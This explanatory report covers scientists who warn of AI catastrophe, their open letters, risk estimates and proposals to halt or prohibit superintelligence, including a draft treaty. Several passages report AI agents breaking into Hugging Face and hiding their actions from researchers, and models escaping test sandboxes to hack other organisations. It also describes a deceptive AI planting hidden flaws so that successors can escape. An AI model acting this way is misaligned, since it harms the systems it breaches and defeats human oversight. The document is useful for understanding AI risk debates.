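# What scientists who warn of AI catastrophe want done, and whether their disagreement weakens them

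## Who are the scientists warning of AI catastrophe, and what do they agree on?

Since 2023, several of the scientists whose work made modern artificial intelligence possible have warned that people could lose control of advanced AI systems and that humanity could go extinct as a result. They have taken the warning to parliaments, summits and newspapers, and a looser group of physicists, safety researchers and company scientists has joined them. These scientists largely agree on the danger but disagree on what to do about it. Some ask governments to ban the most powerful systems, while others would test and license them, or look for designs that are safe to build.

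In this report, the diagnosis is the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, such as loss of human control or human extinction. A remedy is what a scientist asks governments, companies or researchers to do about it. It is an open question whether disagreement over remedies weakens the authority these scientists gain from sharing a diagnosis.

### The people

Geoffrey Hinton is the best known of these scientists. At the University of Toronto he pioneered neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Nearly all of today's AI uses them. He has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and a Nobel Prize in physics. He joined Google in 2013. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025), he left in 2023 and began campaigning to convince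 governments, corporations and citizens of the danger.

Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and is the most cited living scientist in any field. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he admitted that for years he had hidden behind the belief that the danger was far off, even though he had read some of the safety literature and his student David Krueger had put the arguments to him. ChatGPT changed his mind. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build trustworthy AI. Canada and Germany gave it C$300 million in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

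CBS News counted Hinton and Bengio among three "godfathers" of AI in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). The third, Yann LeCun, is the prominent dissenter and thinks the risk of extinction is negligible.

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, has studied AI for more than 40 years and published one of the field's standard textbooks in 1995. He founded a safety research centre at Berkeley in 2016. In Bove (2026), *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, Russell accuses governments of a "total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies gamble with everyone's life. Two senior figures at Tsinghua University in Beijing have also signed joint warnings with Western colleagues: Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu.

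Hinton, Russell, Yao and Zhang are also senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which Bengio chairs. The report surveys the evidence and grew out of the first international AI summit, held in Britain in 2023. It makes no policy recommendations, and its contents need not match the advisers' own views.

Others are established in a neighbouring field or are more junior in this one. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz, are physicists who helped found the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. Krueger now teaches machine learning in Montréal. Dan Hendrycks, who has a doctorate in the subject from Berkeley, wrote some of the most widely used tests of AI models and directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco.

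Neither Eliezer Yudkowsky nor Nate Soares holds an academic position. Yudkowsky is self-taught and founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, long before the prize winners took an interest. Soares, a former software engineer, heads it. Calling them scientists stretches the word a little, but they worked out many of the arguments that the professors now make. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought the bleakest version of the case to many readers.

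The newest scientists to join the warnings work at AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement about slowing development. Fortune (2026) named Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, among the signers, along with Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The software developer Simon Willison also noted Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's and former leading scientist at OpenAI who now has his own company. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described a campaign that had moved from sceptics and academics to the people building the technology. These signers have first-hand knowledge of unreleased systems, which most of the professors lack, but they also earn their living from the technology.

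### What they are talking about

These scientists worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, from scientific research to persuasion. No company has announced such a system, but companies do have frontier AI, the term for the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

Frontier systems increasingly work as agents, which take a goal and then plan, use tools, write files, act on the web or hand tasks to other agents, with little or no human supervision. Much of the scientists' diagnosis depends on this ability to act, since a chatbot that only answers questions has fewer ways to do harm on its own.

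Developers make these systems by running enormous amounts of data through a neural network and repeatedly adjusting its connections. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs need more than 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and it requires large stocks of specialised chips, so it is one of the few ingredients of AI that a government could, in principle, measure.

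### The diagnosis in its parts

The most familiar risk is misuse. People could use AI to attack computer networks or make weapons, and they need less skill to do so as the systems improve. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Hinton worries about rulers such as Vladimir Putin giving an AI malicious goals.

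Superintelligence could concentrate power even without an accident or a terrorist attack. A company or government that controlled it could watch everyone, shape public opinion, find its opponents and build weapons that no rival could match. Bengio thinks such a dictatorship would be much harder to remove than the fascist and Soviet ones, which had no such tools. He told 80,000 Hours that he now considers this outcome probably more likely than loss of control. His reason is that he believes he has found a technical way to prevent unintended loss of control, whereas no technical fix stops people from using an obedient AI to rule others.

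These scientists disagree with their critics most sharply about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system that is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and is deployed in a way that gives it the chance.

The tendency is harder to picture, since nobody would want to build it in. In one of their examples, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, even though that goal matched everything in its training.

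Hinton reaches the same worry through a different argument. In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he imagines an AI told to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, though a really smart one would understand that nobody meant that. Hinton is not fully reassured, because more control over the world helps with almost any large task, and a system much cleverer than its makers may take control simply "to get stuff done". Taking control would be a subgoal, a step the system works out for itself to reach the goal it was given.

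In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Humans could still respond, so this was well short of the scenario in the definition. But Hinton points out that the agents worked together and hid what they were doing from the researchers, and he and Bengio both see the break-in as a sign of what they had expected.

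The company scientists worry about loss of control because of their own work. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), their statement, says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then run "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Bengio, an academic critic of the industry, describes nearly the same danger as some of its chief scientists. His most urgent request to the companies is not to let untrusted AI design its successors, because a deceptive system could plant hidden flaws in the code that help later versions escape.

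### How far the agreement goes

Scientists who warn of AI catastrophe agree that it is possible and would be bad enough to justify acting before anyone has proof, but they disagree on how likely it is. Several have estimated the probability, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects many of these estimates second-hand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the statements behind two of them, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of a large 2023 survey of AI researchers.

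| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | over 95% | "doom", loosely defined |
| Hendrycks | over 80% | "doom", loosely defined |
| Amodei | 10–25% | something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" |
| Bengio (2023) | 20% | AI turning out "catastrophic" |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades |
| AI researchers (2023 survey) | median 5%, mean 16.2% | extinction, or permanent and severe loss of human power |
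| LeCun | under 0.01% | "doom", loosely defined |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one because "catastrophic" can include outcomes well short of extinction. Bengio's 20 percent and Hinton's 10 to 20 percent may therefore be further apart than they look, or closer. Hinton's figure also varies with the question. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50 percent. He has said elsewhere that his private impression is above 50 percent, and that he arrives at 10 to 20 percent after giving weight to colleagues who worry less.

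Of the 1,321 researchers who answered that survey question, half gave 5 percent or less, and a minority with much higher answers pulled the mean up to 16.2 percent. Hinton and Bengio are thus more worried than the typical researcher, but they are not outliers like Yudkowsky and Hendrycks. Bengio and colleagues note that some experts find the worst scenarios implausible, either because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or because they think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

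None of these figures comes from a calculation that another scientist could repeat. For Bengio that hardly matters, because he told 80,000 Hours that he would not accept even a 1 percent risk of disaster. By that standard, everyone in the table except LeCun has reason enough to act, whether their estimate is 10 percent or 95 percent. The difference between those estimates may well matter when deciding what to do.

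### Why they need to be believed

Political scientists use the term "norm entrepreneur" for a person or group that tries to persuade states and others to accept a new standard of proper behaviour. The classic case is Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who saw thousands of wounded soldiers lying untended after the battle of Solferino in 1859. He published a book about it and argued that armies should spare the wounded and those who nurse them. In 1864 twelve states signed the first Geneva Convention, which made that a rule of war.

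Dunant had to rely on readers believing his account of what he had seen, because he could not give orders to any army. The AI scientists are in a weaker position in one respect, since nobody has witnessed the catastrophe they describe. A minister who cannot check their technical argument has to rely on their judgement, which is why their prizes and citation counts matter and why opponents attack those credentials.

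Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI, said of Hinton in September 2026, "All of his predictions have been wrong." He also called the 10 to 20 percent figure "not grounded on science", as reported in Constantin (2026), *'We're creating alien beings'*. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would get on a bus after hearing it had a 10 percent chance of crashing. This is a fair answer on the substance, but it assumes the 10 percent figure that Huang had disputed.

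The scientists give governments conflicting advice. In October 2025 Hinton signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence. In September 2026 he said that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and asked for independent evaluators to test models, much as the US drug regulator has to approve a medicine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, contains a draft treaty that would halt the race to superintelligence everywhere. Scientists at the AI companies want tools for slowing development, but keep building in the meantime. Bengio wants treaties too, but he also thinks he knows how to build a safe superintelligence and wants governments to pay for the work. A strict halt could stop him from trying it at full scale.

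## What have they asked for in joint statements, and did the signers mean the same thing?

Between March 2023 and October 2026, many scientists who warn of AI catastrophe signed one or more of four open letters that made news well beyond their field. The request changed from letter to letter, and people who signed the same letter often wanted different things from it.

### A six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, usually called the pause letter, is dated 22 March 2023 and reached the press a week later. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and it wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly.

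A pause is a stop for a set period. A moratorium lasts until certain conditions are met, while a prohibition makes it illegal to build a particular kind of system. A prohibition that can be lifted under certain conditions may have the same effect as a moratorium.

The institute asked for more than a six-month pause, and its letter already contained most of the remedies that these scientists now argue over. During the pause, companies and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors were to check that developers followed them. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on AI output, certification, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

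In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute conceded that all this would take longer than six months. It also admitted that "more powerful than GPT-4" had no exact meaning, and suggested using training compute as a proxy, so the pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signers learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign.

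Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures at the launch, including Elon Musk's and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, put the total above 50,000 two months later, but the institute's page now shows 31,810. The total may have fallen because the institute tightened its checks after someone maliciously added false names before the launch.

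### Why people signed it

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers what they had hoped to achieve. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signers with public addresses and to nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people; others filled in a form. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

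The sample is small and leans towards MIT, and the roughly three-quarters who did not reply may have thought differently. But the institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers before the launch, and the students wrote to people near the top of the list, whose names gave the letter its credibility.

Almost none of the signers interviewed had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and more than a few thought a pause was unrealistic or the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signer expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and one anonymous signer had not read all of it.

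They signed anyway to draw attention to the issue. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted regulators to act and did not think a thousand signatures would achieve anything by themselves. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies some cover to be cautious.

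Their own remedies ranged from inspection to a complete stop:

- Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. He wanted outsiders to be able to examine the data and methods behind new models.
- Benjamin Rosman, of the University of the Witwatersrand, would have kept the largest models away from the general public.
- Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), wanted strong rules for industry but none that would hold back research.
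- Vardi and Phillip Isola of MIT both raised the idea of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, though with varying certainty.
- James Koppel, a software specialist, thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4. Like Bengio, he considered even a 1 percent chance of disaster too high.

The signers of the pause letter did not all agree on the danger either. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe, and many worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs or the power of a few companies. The letter is therefore poor evidence about experts who agree on the danger but disagree on what to do about it. The signers did agree that companies were moving too fast and that the market alone would not fix this.

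Two days after the letter reached the press, the Future of Life Institute wrote that not all signers agreed completely with the letter, that this was "OK", and that full consensus on such difficult issues was impossible. Rosman described his own signature similarly, saying he had weighed up the letter and found that on average it matched what he believed.

People can reasonably sign a petition that way, but their signatures are then weaker grounds for telling a government that a thousand experts want a six-month pause.

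### A warning with no remedy

In May 2023 Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a much shorter text, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signers say that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They do not ask for a pause, a law or a new agency.

The Center had found that people hesitated to talk about the most severe risks. It wanted to open up that discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the risks seriously. A belief is common knowledge when people not only hold it but also know that the others do. A professor who has kept quiet about a fear of extinction will find it much easier to speak after seeing Hinton's name on a list. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, also expressed the hope of moving the subject into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss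 without losing respect.

Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signers at the launch, and TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* later put the number above 500. The list was far shorter than the pause letter's but carried more weight. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Zhang signed, and so did Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who ran three of the leading AI companies. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff confirmed every signature by email or personal contact.

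The one-sentence statement on extinction risk is the clearest agreement on record about the danger AI poses. Many people signed the pause letter while thinking the idea of extinction was absurd, but nobody who thought that could have signed this statement.

But the statement didn't commit its signers to anything. In the press release, Hendrycks called for guardrails, new institutions and global action on the scale of the effort against nuclear war. The statement included none of this, so Altman could sign it and keep building larger models without contradicting himself, and could even argue that a careful company had to stay in the lead.

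### A prohibition with conditions

The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg reported the launch that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

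Anyone could sign online. The statement had 32,214 signatures when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about it soon after the launch in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and the institute has since listed 134,015. Besides scientists, the signers included Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and several evangelical leaders.

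The institute's press release for the October launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, shows how differently some of them understood the text. It is cited here as Hardin (2026) because its web page now carries a March 2026 date. In it, Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and calls it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" for a technology whose own developers think it might cause human extinction. In the same release, Tegmark, the institute's president, says that "experts want to ban it".

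Russell has a point, because drug regulators keep every new medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe, and people don't usually call that a ban on medicine. Tegmark makes the same comparison in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (2025), but he writes that the American system can be seen as a strict ban on releasing medicines that have not gone through trials and won approval. If so, the same rule can be described as a ban or a licence, and Russell chose the milder description.

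But the wording goes further than that. The signers want to prohibit development itself, while a drug company can develop a medicine long before it has permission to sell it. They also require broad agreement among scientists, while a drug regulator can rule on the evidence from trials without it. And they require public buy-in, which is separate from safety, so the prohibition would stay if most people did not want a superintelligence, even if every expert judged it safe.

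In ordinary usage, this is a conditional prohibition, or a moratorium. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* used "moratorium" in its headline on the statement. Russell's phrase "in the usual sense" makes his description partly defensible, since people often use both words for a stop that stays in place regardless of evidence. But his description leaves out half the conditions in the statement he signed.

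Other signers lean the opposite way. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines "immoral" and "completely unnecessary". His moral objection would remain even if better engineering removed the danger. The actor Stephen Fry saw no need to pursue superintelligence, since ordinary AI could bring the benefits. Neither explicitly asked for a permanent ban, but a scientific consensus seems unlikely to change their minds.

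Bengio, by contrast, said in the same release that "to safely advance toward superintelligence" we must first work out how to design systems that are incapable of harming people. He treats the prohibition as a stage on the way to building superintelligence, while Moore treats it as a reason never to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute has offered its draft treaty as an example of how the prohibition could work in practice, and thinks the prohibition might last for decades. Soares signed the statement too, although he would have written a different one, because he did not want to fall out with allies over small differences.

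These differences would matter a lot if anyone tried to turn the statement into law. Bengio, Russell, Moore and Soares can all support the same rule while superintelligence is plainly unsafe. They would disagree about the rule if a respected group of scientists announced that it knew how to build superintelligence safely, and Bengio already hopes to lead such a group.

### Containment and reporting

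*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (October 2026) deals with systems that already exist and makes three recommendations. In the preceding months, several organisations had disclosed that their AI models had escaped from badly secured test environments and broken into other organisations' computers.

The first concerns sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models. The signers want anyone who builds, tests or deploys a model capable of cyberattacks to adopt much stronger sandboxes immediately, starting by "airgapping" the model, or disconnecting it from the internet. They also want an international body to set standards for looser arrangements that give a model some access to the outside world, and to keep a record of containment failures. Organisations would have to report such failures to that body, which would eventually make them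 public.

The letter has 420 signers, including Hinton and Bengio. They come from 34 countries, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Reuters attributed the letter to the scientists themselves and did not name an organisation behind it. Karadeglija's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) also described the senders only as an international group of scientists, dozens of them Canadian academics.

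These requests are modest and practical compared with a prohibition on superintelligence, and a company could start airgapping its models immediately. But journalists made them sound tougher than they are. Reuters wrote in its headline that the new body would enforce safety standards, and Nichols (2026) called it a regulator in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Under the letter's proposal, the body would write standards and record failures. Reporting would be compulsory, but the signers do not say who, if anyone, would punish a company that ignored the standards.

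These signers ask for less than the signers of earlier statements did, and they also describe a smaller danger. They expect future incidents to do far more damage to critical infrastructure, but they do not mention extinction or superintelligence. They say the break-ins may have happened because the models' aims were not what their makers intended, or because the companies neglected ordinary security, and they want more work on both problems.

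A security researcher such as Dan Boneh of Stanford can therefore sign without taking a position on whether AI will end humanity. LeCun did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and do not point to existential risk, a view close to one of the letter's two explanations.

### Who signed what

The table lists confirmed signatures for some of the people in this debate. A dash marks an unconfirmed signature, which doesn't necessarily mean the person refused to sign.

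| Who | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | Cybersecurity letter (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | signed | signed | signed | signed |
| Hinton | – | signed | signed | signed |
| Russell | signed | signed | signed | – |
| Tegmark | signed | signed | organised | – |
| Barto | signed | signed | – | – |
| Zhang | – | signed | – | – |
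| Hendrycks | – | signed | – | – |
| Soares | – | – | signed | – |
| Altman | – | signed | declined | – |
| Amodei | – | signed | declined | – |

Bengio's row shows that in three and a half years he has supported a time-limited pause, a warning that proposed no remedy, a conditional prohibition, and a set of security standards. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from Mila, the institute he founded in Montréal, confirms that he signed the pause letter and helped draft it.

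These requests are more consistent than they sound because they concern different systems. Someone can sensibly want companies to disconnect today's hacking models from the internet and also want nobody to build a superintelligence.

The change from the pause letter to the cybersecurity letter is harder to explain in that way. In 2023 Bengio wanted no one to train a system more powerful than GPT-4 until independent auditors could check it against shared safety rules. By 2026 companies had trained many such systems, and he was asking them to use better sandboxes. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded that the pause letter had done nothing to slow the industry. He may well have kept his first preference and asked for what he could still get, but a minister who has only the two letters cannot tell.

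Hinton's record is similar, since he made his steering-wheel remark after signing the call for a prohibition and before signing the cybersecurity letter. He, Bengio and Zhang have also signed statements from the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Amodei signed the extinction sentence, turned down the call for a prohibition, and in July 2026 joined the company employees who want tools for slowing down.

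Some scientists want a ban and others want regulation, but individual scientists, including Bengio, have also changed their positions over the years. Critics who complain that "the scientists" cannot agree would need to specify which year's views they mean.

### Vague on purpose

Critics of the superintelligence statement think its organisers got so many signatures by leaving out whatever people might disagree about. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made this criticism most carefully, in an exchange that Mowshowitz recorded. He argued that any version precise enough to carry out "would not feel nice to sign", because supporters would have to choose between two dangers. Unless all countries took part, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. If they did all take part, the world would need an organisation with enormous power to stop people, which Ball considered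 the worse danger.

An OpenAI employee raised a similar objection in the comments on Tegmark's essay. The employee wrote that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, and even less agreement on what it means to work on superintelligence rather than AI in general. The employee also expected a prohibition to drive the work into secrecy.

The complaint about definitions is fair. The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but the launch press release uses the phrase "most cognitive tasks". A system could meet the looser description years before the stricter one. The statement also doesn't specify who would impose the prohibition, how anyone would measure scientific consensus, or whether public buy-in requires a vote.

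Supporters therefore disagree about whether the prohibition would change anything soon. Mowshowitz, who signed, pointed out that the loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, and that if they are right, any reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development in that time. Soares, whose institute wants a worldwide halt, also signed the statement.

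Tegmark does not deny that the text is vague, but says experts and legislators should settle the wording of laws once the political will exists. He points out that people agreed the law should forbid child pornography before anyone had settled who counts as a child. He also used the example of child labour in his exchange with Ball. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the statement on similar grounds, saying that people first establish that many of them care about something and then work out plans.

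Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Another difference is that campaigners against child labour could point to children in mines and factories, whose cases were clear despite disputes over the exact age limit, while no one can point to a superintelligence. The definition of superintelligence determines whether the prohibition affects every large AI company now or none of them for years, so leaving it until later postpones most of the argument.

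Still, the best evidence that the statement has substance is who refused to sign it. Tegmark personally offered it to the chief executives of the leading American AI companies, and none signed. Altman and Amodei had both signed the extinction sentence two years earlier. They evidently thought the new text would commit them to something, presumably to not racing to build superintelligence. Tegmark says one of his main aims was to separate those who want the race from those who do not. By that measure the statement worked better than the extinction sentence, which both groups could sign.

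Some refusals to sign are weaker evidence of disagreement. An employee of a top AI company told Tegmark that he would have signed if he had not feared for his career. Another commenter, who had signed in 2023, liked the condition about scientific consensus and declined to sign only because they distrusted deciding such a question by polls or a vote.

The organisers' description of their purpose is also more modest than their headline. In the introduction to the statement, the Future of Life Institute hopes to show how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". Bengio, Russell, Moore and Soares all do. But Tegmark took their signatures to mean that "experts want to ban it", even though Russell had just explained that he did not want a ban in the usual sense of the word.

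A precise request would have had drawbacks too. Mowshowitz refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought it was deeply flawed, but he was glad at first that it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad. He writes that opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if all those people had wanted that pause at that moment, though most had not.

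## Who wants AI development halted or superintelligence banned, and how would that work?

The organisers of the superintelligence statement left definitions and enforcement for later. Other scientists and campaigners have proposed some of those details, including exact limits in a draft treaty. But they don't all want to stop the same thing, and their requests are easy to confuse.

### Different things to stop

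In September 2026 David Krueger called for "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development", as Vennavally-Rao reported in *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'* (2026). Two days earlier Amodei had published an essay asking companies to slow down. Krueger welcomed the essay but thought Amodei's plan was too slow and did not go far enough.

Krueger would enforce the moratorium by removing the hardware. His April 2026 blog post, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, proposes an international agreement to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Only a few companies can make such chips. The leader, TSMC in Taiwan, uses machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, with lenses from Zeiss in Germany. Governments would compensate the companies and pay people to hand in stray chips, perhaps well above what the chips cost.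 Krueger thinks consumers would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years.

The Statement on Superintelligence is much narrower, because it would prohibit only superintelligence. A company could keep training bigger models as long as none was superintelligent, but nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a much wider halt for that reason. They argue in their book that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the book's website, says that preventing superintelligence for decades essentially means "stopping AI research and development entirely", because the dangerous thresholds are unknown. They would stop production of new AI chips, monitor existing ones, and outlaw research that improves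 AI algorithms. They call these first-draft ideas and point out that they are not experts in international law.

Hendrycks joined this group late, having argued against a moratorium in 2025. In November 2026 he called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, according to Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026). He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years and a "more blunt intervention" was now necessary. He would exempt specialised systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes.

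| Who | What would stop | What would happen to today's AI | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger | building more powerful AI and making advanced AI chips | most of it would go, along with the chips | when people have solved the technical and social problems |
| Superintelligence statement | building superintelligence | nothing | when scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
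| Yudkowsky and Soares | nearly all AI research and the production of AI chips | it could run on monitored chips | probably after decades |
| Hendrycks | the largest training runs | companies could keep selling it | no fixed date |

### The draft treaty

The most detailed plan for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at Soares's institute published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council where each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would do the daily work.

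The researchers define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that, so they add a presumption that anyone who trains a model beyond the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then only have to count arithmetic operations rather than judge how clever a system is.

The limits work as follows:

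- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must report the run beforehand, open their code and data to inspection, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the site, must approve the run in writing.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, though the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.
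- For models that existed before the treaty, further training is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

The last rule exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released many of them for anyone to download, so governments could not recall them but could still stop people from making large changes to them.

These limits are strict enough that it would have been illegal to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest training runs now use more than a hundred times the permitted maximum. The researchers would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute instead and leave a margin in case algorithms improve.

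### How long sixteen chips would take

The draft treaty would require anyone who owns more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to keep it in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at its top speed for 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. Sixteen of them running at that speed for a week, or about 600,000 seconds, would do almost exactly 10^22 operations, the point where monitoring begins. Reaching 10^24 would take them a hundred times as long, or about two years.

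Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A run's utilisation is the share of top speed it achieves, so a run at 50 percent utilisation takes twice as long as it would at top speed.

| Speed of 16 H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of 16-bit speed | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 50% of 16-bit speed | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
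| 30% of 16-bit speed | 24 days | 8 months | 6 years 8 months |

The researchers also give 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP. They assume 50 percent utilisation, but they also assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, so the two assumptions cancel out. The first row of the table is therefore already a realistic best case for someone who uses 8-bit numbers well.

Small clusters are therefore too slow to be much use for cheating, and poor utilisation makes them slower still. But a large data centre with a hundred thousand H100s at 40 percent utilisation would pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Monthly inspections would be too infrequent to catch this, so the researchers want continuous monitoring on site.

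### Chips, research and force

Each country would have 120 days to find its larger chip clusters, register them and put them in declared buildings. Owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a bigger data centre and use them remotely. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards and approve every transfer, and countries outside the treaty would normally get none.

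Inspectors would use cameras, measure power consumption, and rerun some of a data centre's declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

The parties would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish this research. The researchers call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think a cap on compute would fail without it. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work.

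If one country suspected another of cheating, it could request an inspection of the site at 24 hours' notice. But the executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil. Both countries would therefore also need their own spies and satellites, which the researchers expect them to rely on heavily.

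Enforcement would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of anyone trying to build superintelligence, including countries that never signed. The other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice and first surrender or destroy its AI chips and chip-making machines.

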